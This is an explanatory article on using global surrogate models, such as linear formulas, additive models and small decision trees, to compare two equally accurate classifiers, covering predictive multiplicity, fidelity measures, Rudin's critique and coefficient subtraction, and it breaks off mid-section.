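# Global surrogate models for comparing two machine learning models, and how they differ from explanations in words

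## Why two equally accurate models need comparing

A global surrogate is a simple, readable model, such as a linear formula or a small decision tree, that imitates the predictions of another machine learning model over its whole range of inputs. People mostly use surrogates to understand one opaque model at a time, but a surrogate can also help compare two models by showing where they behave alike and where they differ. Given examples of what two models predict, a language model can also describe the differences in ordinary prose. Both methods exist because people can learn very little from accuracy, the usual measure of a model, about how two equally accurate models differ.

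### Models, labels and accuracy

In machine learning, a model is a function from inputs to predictions. The input is a list of features, which are recorded facts about a case. For a loan application, the features might be the applicant's age, income, existing debts and years in their current job. The label is the true outcome the model is meant to predict, here whether the borrower repaid. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels of past cases reasonably well.

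Many models compute a score, such as an estimated 0.72 probability of repayment, and compare it with a threshold to reach a decision. A classifier is a model whose final output is one of a fixed set of classes, such as "will repay" and "will default".

A model can do well on the cases it learned from by memorising their quirks. Developers therefore keep some labelled cases out of training and use them only for testing. Accuracy on these held-out data is the share of predictions that match the labels. With $f(x_i)$ for the prediction on the $i$-th of $n$ cases and $y_i$ for its label, the error rate of a model $f$ is

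$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Accuracy is $1 - R(f)$.

### Two models for the same loans

Suppose a bank tests two classifiers, A and B, on 1,000 held-out loan applicants. All of them received a loan in the past, so the bank knows who repaid. Each model is right about 850 of them, and the two are tied at 85% accuracy. Their errors fall like this:

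| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 750 | 100 | 850 |
| **A wrong** | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

With only two possible answers, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, because two wrong answers must be the same. A and B therefore disagree about 200 applicants. The disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models give different predictions, is 20%. If the bank replaced A with B, its accuracy on these cases would stay the same, but its decision would change for one applicant in five.

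Accuracy fixes the totals in the margins of the table and leaves the four inner cells open. Had A and B erred on the same 150 people, they would never have disagreed. Had their errors not overlapped at all, they would have disagreed about 300. In general, if $c$ is the share of cases that both models get wrong, then $f$ errs alone on $R(f) - c$ of the cases and $g$ errs alone on $R(g) - c$, so for two classes the disagreement rate is

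$$d(f,g) = R(f) + R(g) - 2c.$$

The two accuracies give the first two terms, but finding $c$ requires comparing the models' predictions case by case. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) call the disagreement rate "churn" and prove that it is at most $R(f) + R(g)$ for any number of classes. They add that two imperfect models may still agree on every case, so accuracy alone is not enough to determine churn.

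A raw agreement figure can also mislead, because accurate models agree a good deal by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of two independent models with 90% accuracy, which will agree on at least 81% of cases simply because both are usually right. For A and B, independent errors would produce agreement on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 74.5\%$ of applicants. The observed 80% is only a little higher. A measure known as error consistency makes the correction explicit by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the largest possible agreement beyond chance:

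$$\frac{0.80 - 0.745}{1 - 0.745} \approx 0.22.$$

A value of 0 would mean no more overlap than chance and 1 would mean complete agreement, so A and B have much less in common than "80% agreement" suggests.

The bank's choice of model decides the outcome for the 200 applicants on whom the models disagree. The choice can also matter legally, because US credit laws such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to justify a denial. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports the argument that a bank will find a denial harder to justify if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

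### How often this happens

Real pairs of models do behave like A and B, though the rate varies a great deal. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, gave the phenomenon its current name, predictive multiplicity. A prediction problem has this property when competing models that are almost equally good make conflicting predictions. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls such a group of well-performing but diverse models a "Rashomon set", named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime.

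Marx and colleagues used records of 5,380 people from the COMPAS dataset, which the news organisation ProPublica assembled to study a tool for predicting reoffending. They fitted the linear classifier with the lowest training error, then searched all linear classifiers with a training error at most one percentage point higher for the one that disagreed with the first most often. On held-out data, the two had error rates of 33.4% and 34.5% but gave different predictions for 15.1% of people. They also found that, for 44% of people in the training data, at least one classifier within the one-point limit gave the opposite prediction to the first.

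These are worst cases because Marx and colleagues deliberately searched for models that conflict. When they fitted 1,100 linear models with an ordinary statistical package, varying only its standard settings, the largest disagreement was 7%, and 10% of people had a prediction that depended on which model was used. An analyst who tries a handful of models may therefore see little conflict and wrongly conclude that little exists.

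Equally accurate models can also disagree substantially when nobody has searched for models that disagree. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same image classifier ten times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and changed only the random elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy stayed at about 76%, but two runs typically disagreed on 15% of the test images. The full sets of predicted probabilities also differed substantially, so the disagreements were not just the result of tiny shifts that tipped the final answer from one class to another.

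Language models show the same pattern. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers to the 12,032 multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Models with comparable accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among the best models, those above 60% accuracy, the range was 16% to 38%. These rates are not directly comparable with the bank's 20%, because two models can both get a multiple-choice question wrong and still choose different answers, which cannot happen with yes-or-no predictions. The choice of model also had a considerable practical effect. Yang and Wang had eight language models grade pupils' essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 with the original human graders.

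How often equally accurate models disagree depends heavily on the task. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained groups of 50 medical-image classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Almost all the models within a group were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. In a group that classified blood cells, at least one model disagreed with the others on 1.2% of the images; in a group that read breast ultrasounds, this happened on half the images. These are not pairwise disagreement rates, because a group of 50 has many more chances to disagree than a pair does. Since there is no typical rate that the bank can apply to A and B, it has to count their disagreements itself. This requires both models' predictions but no labels, so the bank can do it for new applicants whose outcomes nobody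 knows yet.

### How often, where, and by what logic

Disagreement rates and chance-corrected agreement scores measure only how often the bank's models differ. The bank still doesn't know on which inputs they differ, or what decision logic causes the differences.

The 200 disputed applicants might be scattered over the whole population, or 180 of them might be under 25. The disagreement rate is 20% in both cases, but in the second, the choice between A and B is largely a choice about how to treat young borrowers. *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki, 2021) argues that aggregate scores reveal a conflict between models without helping anyone locate it or act on it. In a test on Boston housing data, the researchers found a pocket of strong disagreement among districts with high crime rates, which the training data covered poorly.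 A developer who knows this can collect more examples from such districts or treat predictions there with special care.

Knowing where two models disagree does not explain why they disagree. Suppose the bank learns that A and B disagree about applicants under 25 with less than a year in their job. A may be scoring applicants lower for being young, B may not be using job history, or both may be responding to something else that tends to accompany youth and a short time in a job. In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) argue that a model that predicts only whether two others will disagree can identify the regions of conflict, but not where in the two models' reasoning the conflict arises. They want that context because users often already have an idea of how a system decides, and a difference is easier to understand when users can relate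 it to that idea.

Two models can differ in logic even when their predictions are identical. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recounts a credit-scoring study in which two models made the same prediction on every data point, although gender influenced one of them and the other relied on variables such as income and tax history. This is called procedural multiplicity. The disagreement rate of zero would not have revealed the difference, yet a regulator would have cared very much which model the lender used. The match also holds only for the data points in the study, and the models might well disagree about applicants with a different mix of gender and income.

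Models with similar accuracy can give very different answers, as a study from Catalonia shows. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 models to predict which released prisoners would return to prison, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. The models had similar accuracy and similar error rates across demographic groups.

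- **How often:** two models drawn at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of the people.
- **On which inputs:** the conflicts clustered among people whose risk scores lay close to the threshold.
- **By what logic:** the weights that the models gave to individual features varied widely, so models that mostly agreed were using quite different scoring rules.

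This is a much milder case of multiplicity than the COMPAS one. Singh and Castillo suggest that their own design may have reduced the multiplicity, because they admitted only models that met fairness limits and never lowered the risk score in response to an adverse factor. They could also compare the models' logic easily, because every model was a short sum of features with whole-number weights that anyone could read. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees can't be read this way.

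There are two main ways to find where two opaque models differ and the logic behind those differences. One is to fit a readable model, either to the predictions of each target model (a model under study) or directly to the pattern of their disagreements, and then inspect its weights or rules. The other is verbalization, in which a language model examines a sample of inputs and predictions and describes in words how the two models differ. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) developed a verbalization method and also considered fitting a readable model to predict one model's output from the input features and the other model's output. They granted that this readable model can reveal similarities in behaviour, but held that it performs a different task from explaining differences in natural language.

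## Fitting a simple model to another model's predictions

If model A is a neural network, the bank's staff cannot read its logic directly, but they can run it on any application, record the scores and fit a global surrogate to them. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs instead of on true outcomes. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) lists distillation as one of three main families of methods for explaining neural networks, along with methods that highlight the influential parts of an input and networks with built-in explanations.

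### The procedure

The bank would fit a surrogate to model A in six steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs, such as 10,000 loan applications, and put some aside for testing.
2. Run A on every input and record its outputs.
3. Choose a class of readable models, such as linear formulas or trees with at most 15 splits.
4. Using only the inputs not put aside, find the member of that class whose outputs come closest to A's.
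5. Measure fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's predictions match A's on the inputs put aside.
6. If fidelity is high enough, read the surrogate's weights, curves or rules as a description of A.

Like counting disagreements, these steps need no true outcomes, so the bank can use current borrowers or even applications that its staff invent. In a car insurance pricing example from the Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, the insurer selects a new dataset for this purpose and runs the original model on it. Because it is fitted without outcomes, a surrogate supports conclusions only about the target model and not about the world, as Loibl (2023) points out in *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models*. If A is wrong about young borrowers, a faithful surrogate of A will be wrong about them in the same way.

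The usual method for the fourth step is least squares. With $f(x_i)$ for A's score on the $i$-th of $n$ applications and $s(x_i)$ for the surrogate's, the fitted surrogate is

$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i) - s(x_i)\big)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the chosen class of readable models. This is ordinary regression with A's output in place of the label. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives a more general objective, with a second term equal to $\lambda$ times a measure of complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of rules. A larger $\lambda$ produces a simpler surrogate that follows the target less closely.

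For scores, the common measure of fidelity is R-squared, calculated against the target's outputs on the held-out inputs:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - s(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\big)^2},$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the target's average output. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than predicting the average every time. The difference $f(x) - s(x)$ is the residual, the part of the target's output that the surrogate does not reproduce. Residuals can be larger than a high R-squared suggests. At 0.96, the typical residual is still $\sqrt{0.04} = 20\%$ of the standard deviation of the target's scores, which may be small beside one model's output but large beside the difference between two models.

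For yes-or-no decisions, fidelity can be measured as the share of cases on which the surrogate and the target agree. Raw agreement can be misleading here too. If A approves 90% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everybody agrees with A 90% of the time. Some researchers therefore report an F1 score for the class of interest, in this case denials. The score combines the share of the surrogate's denials that are also A's with the share of A's denials that the surrogate reproduces.

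There is no agreed threshold for "high enough". Even a surrogate with an R-squared of 0.95 over all applicants may fit the target's predictions poorly for applicants under 25. *Context-Adaptive Inference* warns that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes in the target's behaviour, and recommends flagging the regions where it is unreliable.

### Why scores are more informative than decisions

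Suppose A approves every applicant with a score above 0.5. Applicants scoring 0.51 and 0.98 are both approved, although A rates them very differently. An applicant scoring 0.49 is rejected, despite having almost the same rating as the one scoring 0.51. A surrogate trained on the decisions is fitted to these distortions. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* notes more generally that "soft labels", which are scores instead of definite classes, convey extra information about uncertainty.

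The advantage of scores over yes-or-no decisions is easiest to see when the target model is linear. A linear formula with three features has four unknown numbers, the three weights and a constant, so four suitably chosen scores are enough to calculate them exactly. A decision shows only which side of the threshold an applicant falls on, so a range of formulas will fit all the decisions, however many the bank collects.

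When the score is a probability $p$, researchers often convert it to log-odds (a logit), $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, before fitting. A probability of 0.72 becomes about 0.94. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a model can add up contributions from many features without producing an impossible probability. The conversion also gives more weight to errors in probabilities near 0 or 1. Moving from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the log-odds by 0.04, while moving from 0.98 to 0.99 changes them by 0.70. Least squares on log-odds therefore gives considerable weight to matching A on applicants who were clearly going to be approved, so it is useful to check agreement near the threshold as well if the main concern is decisions.

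### What a reader can see in each class of model

A linear surrogate has the form $s(x) = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_px_p$ and gives the reader one number per feature. It is the quickest type of surrogate to read but also the most restrictive, because it can represent only straight-line effects.

An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

$$s(x) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_p(x_p).$$

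The bank could see from the income curve, for instance, that A's score rises steeply up to some income and then levels off. Single-feature curves cannot show interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. For example, debt might lower the score much more for applicants with low incomes. An additive model can include extra terms $h_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$ for pairs of features, but the reader then has to interpret surfaces as well as curves.

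Decision trees represent interactions more naturally than additive models do. A tree sorts inputs through a series of conditions and gives the same prediction to every input that ends in the same leaf. One path might be "under 25, less than a year in the job, low score". Trees fit gradual slopes poorly because they can only approximate them with many small steps. They are also unstable. Páez notes in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that changing a split near the top alters the whole tree below it. Loibl tested four algorithms that combine trees and additive models by growing a tree with a small additive model in each leaf. Two worked well when effects differed between distinct subgroups. When interactions were smooth, all four needed so many leaves for a good fit that the result was hard to interpret.

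A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that matches an input determines the prediction. Each rule looks simple on its own, but a reader has to remember that the fifth, for example, applies only to inputs that none of the first four matched.

The choice of class can change the content of the account of the target, as well as its length. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey mainly about engineering, warns that equally accurate surrogates of one system can conflict entirely on which features matter. The multiplicity that affects the bank's two models can therefore also affect the surrogates of either one.

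### How to read a coefficient

The coefficient $b_j$ in a linear surrogate is the change in the surrogate's output when feature $j$ rises by one unit and the other features stay the same. Its size depends on the unit, so coefficients should be multiplied by their features' standard deviations before they are compared. Suppose the coefficients are 0.00002 per dollar of income and 0.03 per year of age, and the standard deviations in the sample are $25,000 and 10 years. A difference of one standard deviation then changes the score by 0.5 for income and 0.3 for age, although age has the larger coefficient. This ranking depends on how much the sampled applicants vary in each feature.

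Correlated features cause a more serious problem. If the surrogate leaves out a feature that the target uses, a correlated feature will take over some of its effect. The same can happen with every feature included, if the surrogate cannot reproduce the shape of the target's response. Imagine that A gives 0 points to applicants in their first year of a job and 1 point to everybody else, regardless of age. The sample contains people with 0, 1 and 2 years in their job, and those with 2 years happen to be the only ones over 40. Now consider the linear formula

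$$s = \text{years in job} - \mathbf{1}[\text{over 40}].$$

The formula gives the three groups 0, 1 and 1 points, as A does. Its R-squared is 1, but it suggests that A takes a point off older applicants, when A ignores age. Testing the formula on held-out applicants from the same population will not reveal the mistake, because they follow the same pattern. Testing it on an invented 30-year-old with two years in the job will, because A gives this person 1 point and the formula gives 2.

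Even with a single feature, a surrogate's coefficient depends on the inputs sampled. Suppose A's score rises by one point for every extra $1,000 of income up to $50,000 and stays flat above that. A linear surrogate fitted to applicants spread evenly between $20,000 and $50,000 has a slope of 1. For applicants between $50,000 and $80,000 the slope is 0, and for the whole range it is 0.5, which doesn't match how A responds to income for any applicant. All three are correct least-squares summaries of the same model. A coefficient is therefore meaningful only with a description of the population used to fit it. Invented inputs help separate correlated features, but they also change that population.

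### From human judges to neural networks

Researchers first used this kind of modelling on people. In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman proposed fitting linear formulas to clinicians' judgements, using the information they had about each patient as the features. He called such a formula "paramorphic", meaning that it might reproduce the judgements without following the same mental process. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg applied the idea to 29 clinical psychologists who had diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles. For most of them, a linear model of the psychologist's judgements predicted the actual diagnosis slightly better than the psychologist had, apparently because the model weighted the test scores the same way every time.

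In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* described TREPAN, an algorithm that fits a decision tree to a neural network's predictions. Conventional tree algorithms run short of data as the tree gets deeper, because each split divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and using the network to classify them, so that it considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing any split. It always expands the leaf where a split could most improve the tree's agreement with the network, measured as the share of inputs that reach the leaf multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree.

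With at most 15 splits, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases in four tasks. In one task, recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 splits and were right 91.4% of the time. Conventional trees trained on the true labels averaged 155 splits and were right 90.3% of the time. Counting splits slightly understates the size of TREPAN's trees, since one split can combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three", but they were still much smaller when Craven and Shavlik counted every condition separately.

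In 2006, Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil introduced model compression, training a small neural network to imitate a large collection of models. They wanted a model that ran faster and took up less memory, and people didn't need to be able to read it. Caruana later helped to turn the technique of training on another model's outputs back into a method of explanation.

### Additive surrogates of neural networks

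Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, fitted additive models to the outputs of neural networks by least squares, using scores for numerical predictions and logits for classes. They built the additive models' curves from either small decision trees or splines, which are smooth curves joined from simple pieces, and got nearly the same results. The table gives the spline results for networks with two layers of 512 units. Errors are root-mean-square errors, for which lower is better. AUC is the probability, in percent, that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

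| Task | Network against true outcomes | Surrogate against true outcomes | Surrogate against network (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | error 0.38 | error 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Loan risk scores | error 1.91 | error 2.34 | 1.71 |
| Telescope signals | AUC 94.1 | AUC 90.6 | 1.75 |
| Pneumonia | AUC 82.2 | AUC 82.1 | 0.35 |
| FICO credit data | AUC 79.4 | AUC 79.5 | 0.14 |

On the pneumonia and credit data, the surrogates lost almost nothing. On the bike data, the surrogate's error in matching the network was more than twice the network's own error in predicting demand, probably because demand depends on combinations of factors, such as the hour and whether people are at work that day. On every task, the surrogates were still at least as faithful to the network as the three other global methods tested. However, the comparison favoured the surrogates, because two of the other methods were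 adapted from methods for explaining single predictions, and none of the three was optimised to match the network's output.

Tan and colleagues found more convincing evidence in experiments where they knew what the curves should show. They added 1 to the recorded number of bike rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, retrained the network and fitted a new surrogate, whose humidity curve then had a bump of the right height. They also trained a large and a small network on data from a known formula. The large network's surrogate closely followed the formula's true curves. The small network's surrogate showed a cruder version, in line with that network's larger errors, so the curves were evidently describing the networks and not just the data.

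In the same experiments, Tan and colleagues added the interaction term $x_1x_2$ to the formula, with $x_1$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the curve for $x_2$ did not change. The average of $x_1$ is zero, so the average effect of the new term at any value of $x_2$ is also zero, and the whole term went into the residual. If $x_1$ had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average would have been one half, and the slope of the curve for $x_2$ would have increased by one half. The curves of an additive surrogate therefore include the average part of an interaction, which depends on the sample.

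Researchers can also use a surrogate to find behavior that they then confirm in the target model. The credit data came with an expectation that predictions should move in only one direction as each of 16 features increased. The surrogate's curves ran the expected way for all of them except "months since most recent trade open", which ran the opposite way. Tan and colleagues then varied this feature in the network's inputs, and the predictions rose for 70% of the cases when they should have fallen.

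### Extracted trees and a test with readers

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) returned to trees in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. Like TREPAN, their algorithm generates new inputs for each split. It first fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the real inputs. For each leaf, it then draws inputs from this mixture that satisfy the leaf's conditions, runs the target on them and looks for the split that most reduces impurity, $1 - \sum_y p_y^2$, where $p_y$ is the share of inputs that the target puts in class $y$. Impurity is zero when the target gives every input in a leaf the same class.

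The extracted trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, a standard algorithm that uses only the existing inputs, in all 12 comparisons. For random forests, which combine many trees, the F1 scores were 0.957 against CART's 0.945 on breast cancer data and 0.900 against 0.818 on prostate cancer data. Bastani and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the extracted tree approaches the one that the same procedure would grow from unlimited data. This guarantees stability but not fidelity, since even the ideal tree of a given size may fit the target badly. In practice, the trees were only partly stable. With 20,000 samples per split, two trees extracted from the same target had the same condition at 67% of corresponding nodes, compared with 25% for an older method.

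Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning took part in a study of whether people could use the trees. Each student answered questions about a 31-node tree and a rule list extracted from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. Overall, the students did better with the tree, although it was much larger. On a question about which parts of the model mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the rule list.

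A reader can understand a surrogate correctly and still be wrong about the target if the surrogate misdescribes it, so Bastani and colleagues also checked the answers against the forest itself. Four questions allowed this check. All four answers from the tree were true of the forest, as were three of the four from the rule list, but four questions are too few to establish how reliable either form is. The forest predicted diabetes poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, but this did not affect the exercise because the students were learning about the forest, not the disease.

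### Later measurements

Surrogates can now be very faithful, at least on medical records with a few dozen features. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models to predict outcomes after a stroke, planted flaws in copies of them, and compared two kinds of surrogate for the resulting 32 models. An analyst fitted additive surrogates of 42 terms, including two interactions chosen in advance. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the others after querying each target through a calculation tool. The average R-squared values on held-out patients were:

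| Target model | Analyst's surrogate | Language model's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| Boosted trees | 0.948 | 0.977 |
| Neural network | 0.925 | 0.941 |
| All 32 models | 0.959 | 0.976 |

Before Liu and Yang added the flaws, all the models were almost equally good at ranking patients by risk, so their accuracy did not indicate how easy each would be to imitate. The language model's surrogates were more faithful but also longer. They had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two features, and Liu and Yang concede that a clinician could not take one in at a glance. Because the two kinds of surrogate differ so much in length, the comparison does not show which would be more faithful at equal length. For neural networks, the analyst's surrogates were still off by 0.30 in log-odds on average,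 enough to turn a 50% risk into about 57%.

A surrogate with high fidelity can also miss what makes its target accurate. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports linear surrogates that closely matched a neural network's outputs but predicted the true outcomes less accurately than the network did. Some did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. This is possible because the network's advantage may come from the small part of its output that a linear formula misses.

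### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case against surrogates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal that model, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases it gets wrong cannot trust it. Rudin recommends making the decisions with a readable model instead, which is often about as accurate as a black box when the data has meaningful features. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (Rudin and Carlson, 2019) adds that developers with a black box and an explanation have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

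The word "must" is too strong, because a simple model can exactly reproduce what some complicated models compute. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that require a surrogate to equal its target on every input in a chosen domain. How hard it is to compute such a surrogate depends heavily on the two classes of model. Rudin could reply that the bank should then discard the original, which is good advice for a bank that owns the model, but a regulator or a customer often can't do that. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that interpretability by design cannot be retrofitted to systems already in use.

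For most large models, though, a short surrogate will be wrong somewhere, but several philosophers have argued that it can still be useful. Páez compares simple surrogates to scientific toy models such as the ideal gas, which is literally false but helps people reason about real gases. On this view, a surrogate is good if it approximates the target model reasonably well and tests show that it helps users predict and manipulate the target. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, add that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often fail to describe how the experts reached their judgements. They cite an experiment in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they could see which parts of an X-ray had influenced it. That experiment concerned explanations of single images,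 so it supports global surrogates only indirectly. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) also argues for refining and systematically validating post-hoc explanations rather than abandoning them.

The 90% argument also has a practical answer. If the target model is available to query, users can identify the 10% to distrust by checking whether the two models agree about a particular applicant, and can ignore the surrogate's explanation when they don't.

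Rudin's other complaint is that a surrogate may use different features from the target even when their predictions agree. The example is COMPAS, the tool behind ProPublica's reoffending data. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, found that race had an effect after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, the race coefficient arose in the same way as the penalty for being over 40 in the formula above.

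The remedy is again to change one feature while holding the others fixed and see whether the target's output changes, as Tan and colleagues did with the credit data. Outsiders could not do this with COMPAS because the tool is proprietary and they had only recorded scores. In such cases, Rudin's proposal to call surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of "explanations" seems right, because a good fit to recorded scores doesn't support a stronger claim.

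## Comparing two models through the coefficients of their surrogates

The bank can fit a readable surrogate to model A and another to model B, then compare the two. With linear surrogates, it subtracts one set of coefficients from the other. With additive surrogates, it subtracts curves, such as B's income curve from A's. A positive difference at some income means A's surrogate adds more to the score of applicants with that income than B's does.

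### What the two surrogates must share

The bank should fit both surrogates to the same applicants, because surrogates fitted to different applicants can have different coefficients even if the models are identical.

Both surrogates also need the same features and the same form. If the bank left age out of B's surrogate only, the coefficient for years in the job would include part of the effect of age, and the models would appear to treat job history differently when they don't.

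The outputs must be on one scale too. If A outputs a probability of repayment and B outputs a credit score between 300 and 850, subtracting B's income coefficient of 20 from A's coefficient of 0.1 would be meaningless. If both models produce probabilities, the bank can convert both to log-odds. If a score has no stated meaning, the bank can divide each model's outputs by their standard deviation, or use past outcomes to learn what probability each score corresponds to. Either conversion can erase real differences. For instance, dividing by the standard deviation hides the fact that B's scores are more spread out than A's.

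### Why the subtraction works under least squares

Put the features of $n$ applicants in a matrix $X$, with one row per applicant, one column per feature and a column of ones for the constant. Let $\mathbf{f}$ and $\mathbf{g}$ be the lists of scores from A and B. As long as no column of $X$ is an exact combination of the others, the least-squares coefficients are

$$\mathbf{b}_A = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \mathbf{f}, \qquad \mathbf{b}_B = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \mathbf{g}.$$

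The matrix in front of the scores depends only on the applicants, so it is the same in both formulas. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathbf{b}_A - \mathbf{b}_B = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top (\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{g}).$$

The right-hand side is the formula for a linear surrogate fitted to the difference in scores, so the difference between the two surrogates is the best linear description of how the two models differ on those applicants. The bank can also compute this description with a single regression, using each applicant's score from A minus their score from B as the output.

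The same argument applies to additive surrogates if each curve is a weighted sum of fixed pieces and the bank uses the same pieces and the same amount of smoothing for both models. It fails if the fitting procedure selects features based on the models' outputs, because it may then select different features for A and B.

This example uses two yes-or-no features, high income and a settled job, and a sample with equal numbers of applicants in each of the four combinations. The scores are in log-odds.

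| Applicant | Score from A | Score from B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, new job | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High income, new job | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Low income, settled job | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| High income, settled job | 4 | 5 | −1 |

In a balanced sample like this, the coefficient of a feature is the average score of the applicants who have it minus the average score of those who don't. For A, the coefficient of high income is $3.5 - 0.5 = 3$. Doing this for each feature and each model gives

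$$s_A = 3\,\text{income} + 1\,\text{job}, \qquad s_B = -0.5 + 2\,\text{income} + 3\,\text{job},$$

$$s_A - s_B = 0.5 + 1\,\text{income} - 2\,\text{job}.$$

Fitting a formula to the last column of the table gives the same result. A adds one point more than B for a high income, and B adds two points more than A for a settled job. As a first explanation of the disagreements, the bank can say that A relies mainly on income and B relies more on job history.

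The formula only approximates the difference between the models. It predicts a difference of 1.5 for applicants with a high income and a new job, but the true difference is 2. The error arises because B's features interact, so a high income adds one point for applicants in a new job and three for those in a settled one. The R-squared is 1 for A's surrogate and 0.93 for B's, but 0.83 for the difference formula. With other models, the residuals can contain far more of the difference.

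### Why it fails for trees and logistic regression

A tree algorithm chooses its splits based on the model's outputs. If it splits first on income for A and on age for B, the two trees have no matching parts to subtract. The bank could subtract the trees' predictions, but the result would be a set of overlapping regions much harder to read than either tree. Using the same splits for both models would let the bank subtract the trees leaf by leaf, since each leaf would contain a simple average, but those splits might suit neither model. Tree-based comparison methods therefore work differently.

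Logistic regression is the usual choice when the bank has only yes-or-no decisions. It models the probability of a "yes" as $\sigma(\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{x})$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns log-odds into probabilities. The fitted coefficients solve

$$\sum_i \mathbf{x}_i\big(y_i - \sigma(\mathbf{b}^\top \mathbf{x}_i)\big) = 0,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial. Because $\sigma$ is curved, subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A does not leave an equation of the same kind for the difference in coefficients. The difference between two decisions can also be −1, 0 or 1, and ordinary logistic regression accepts only two outcomes.

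The size of logistic coefficients also depends on how predictable the decisions are from the features, not only on how much each feature matters. If A and B give income and age the same relative importance but B's decisions also depend on many things outside the surrogate, all of B's coefficients will be closer to zero. A bank that subtracted one set from the other would then find differences in every feature. If a linear rule reproduces a model's decisions perfectly, the coefficients grow without limit. Neither problem arises when the bank has scores, converts them to log-odds and fits them by least squares.

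### An interval for the difference

A different sample of applicants would produce slightly different coefficients, so some differences between surrogates will be accidental. The usual protection is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For the coefficient of feature $j$, the interval is approximately

$$(b_{A,j} - b_{B,j}) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(b_{A,j}) + \mathrm{Var}(b_{B,j}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(b_{A,j}, b_{B,j})}.$$

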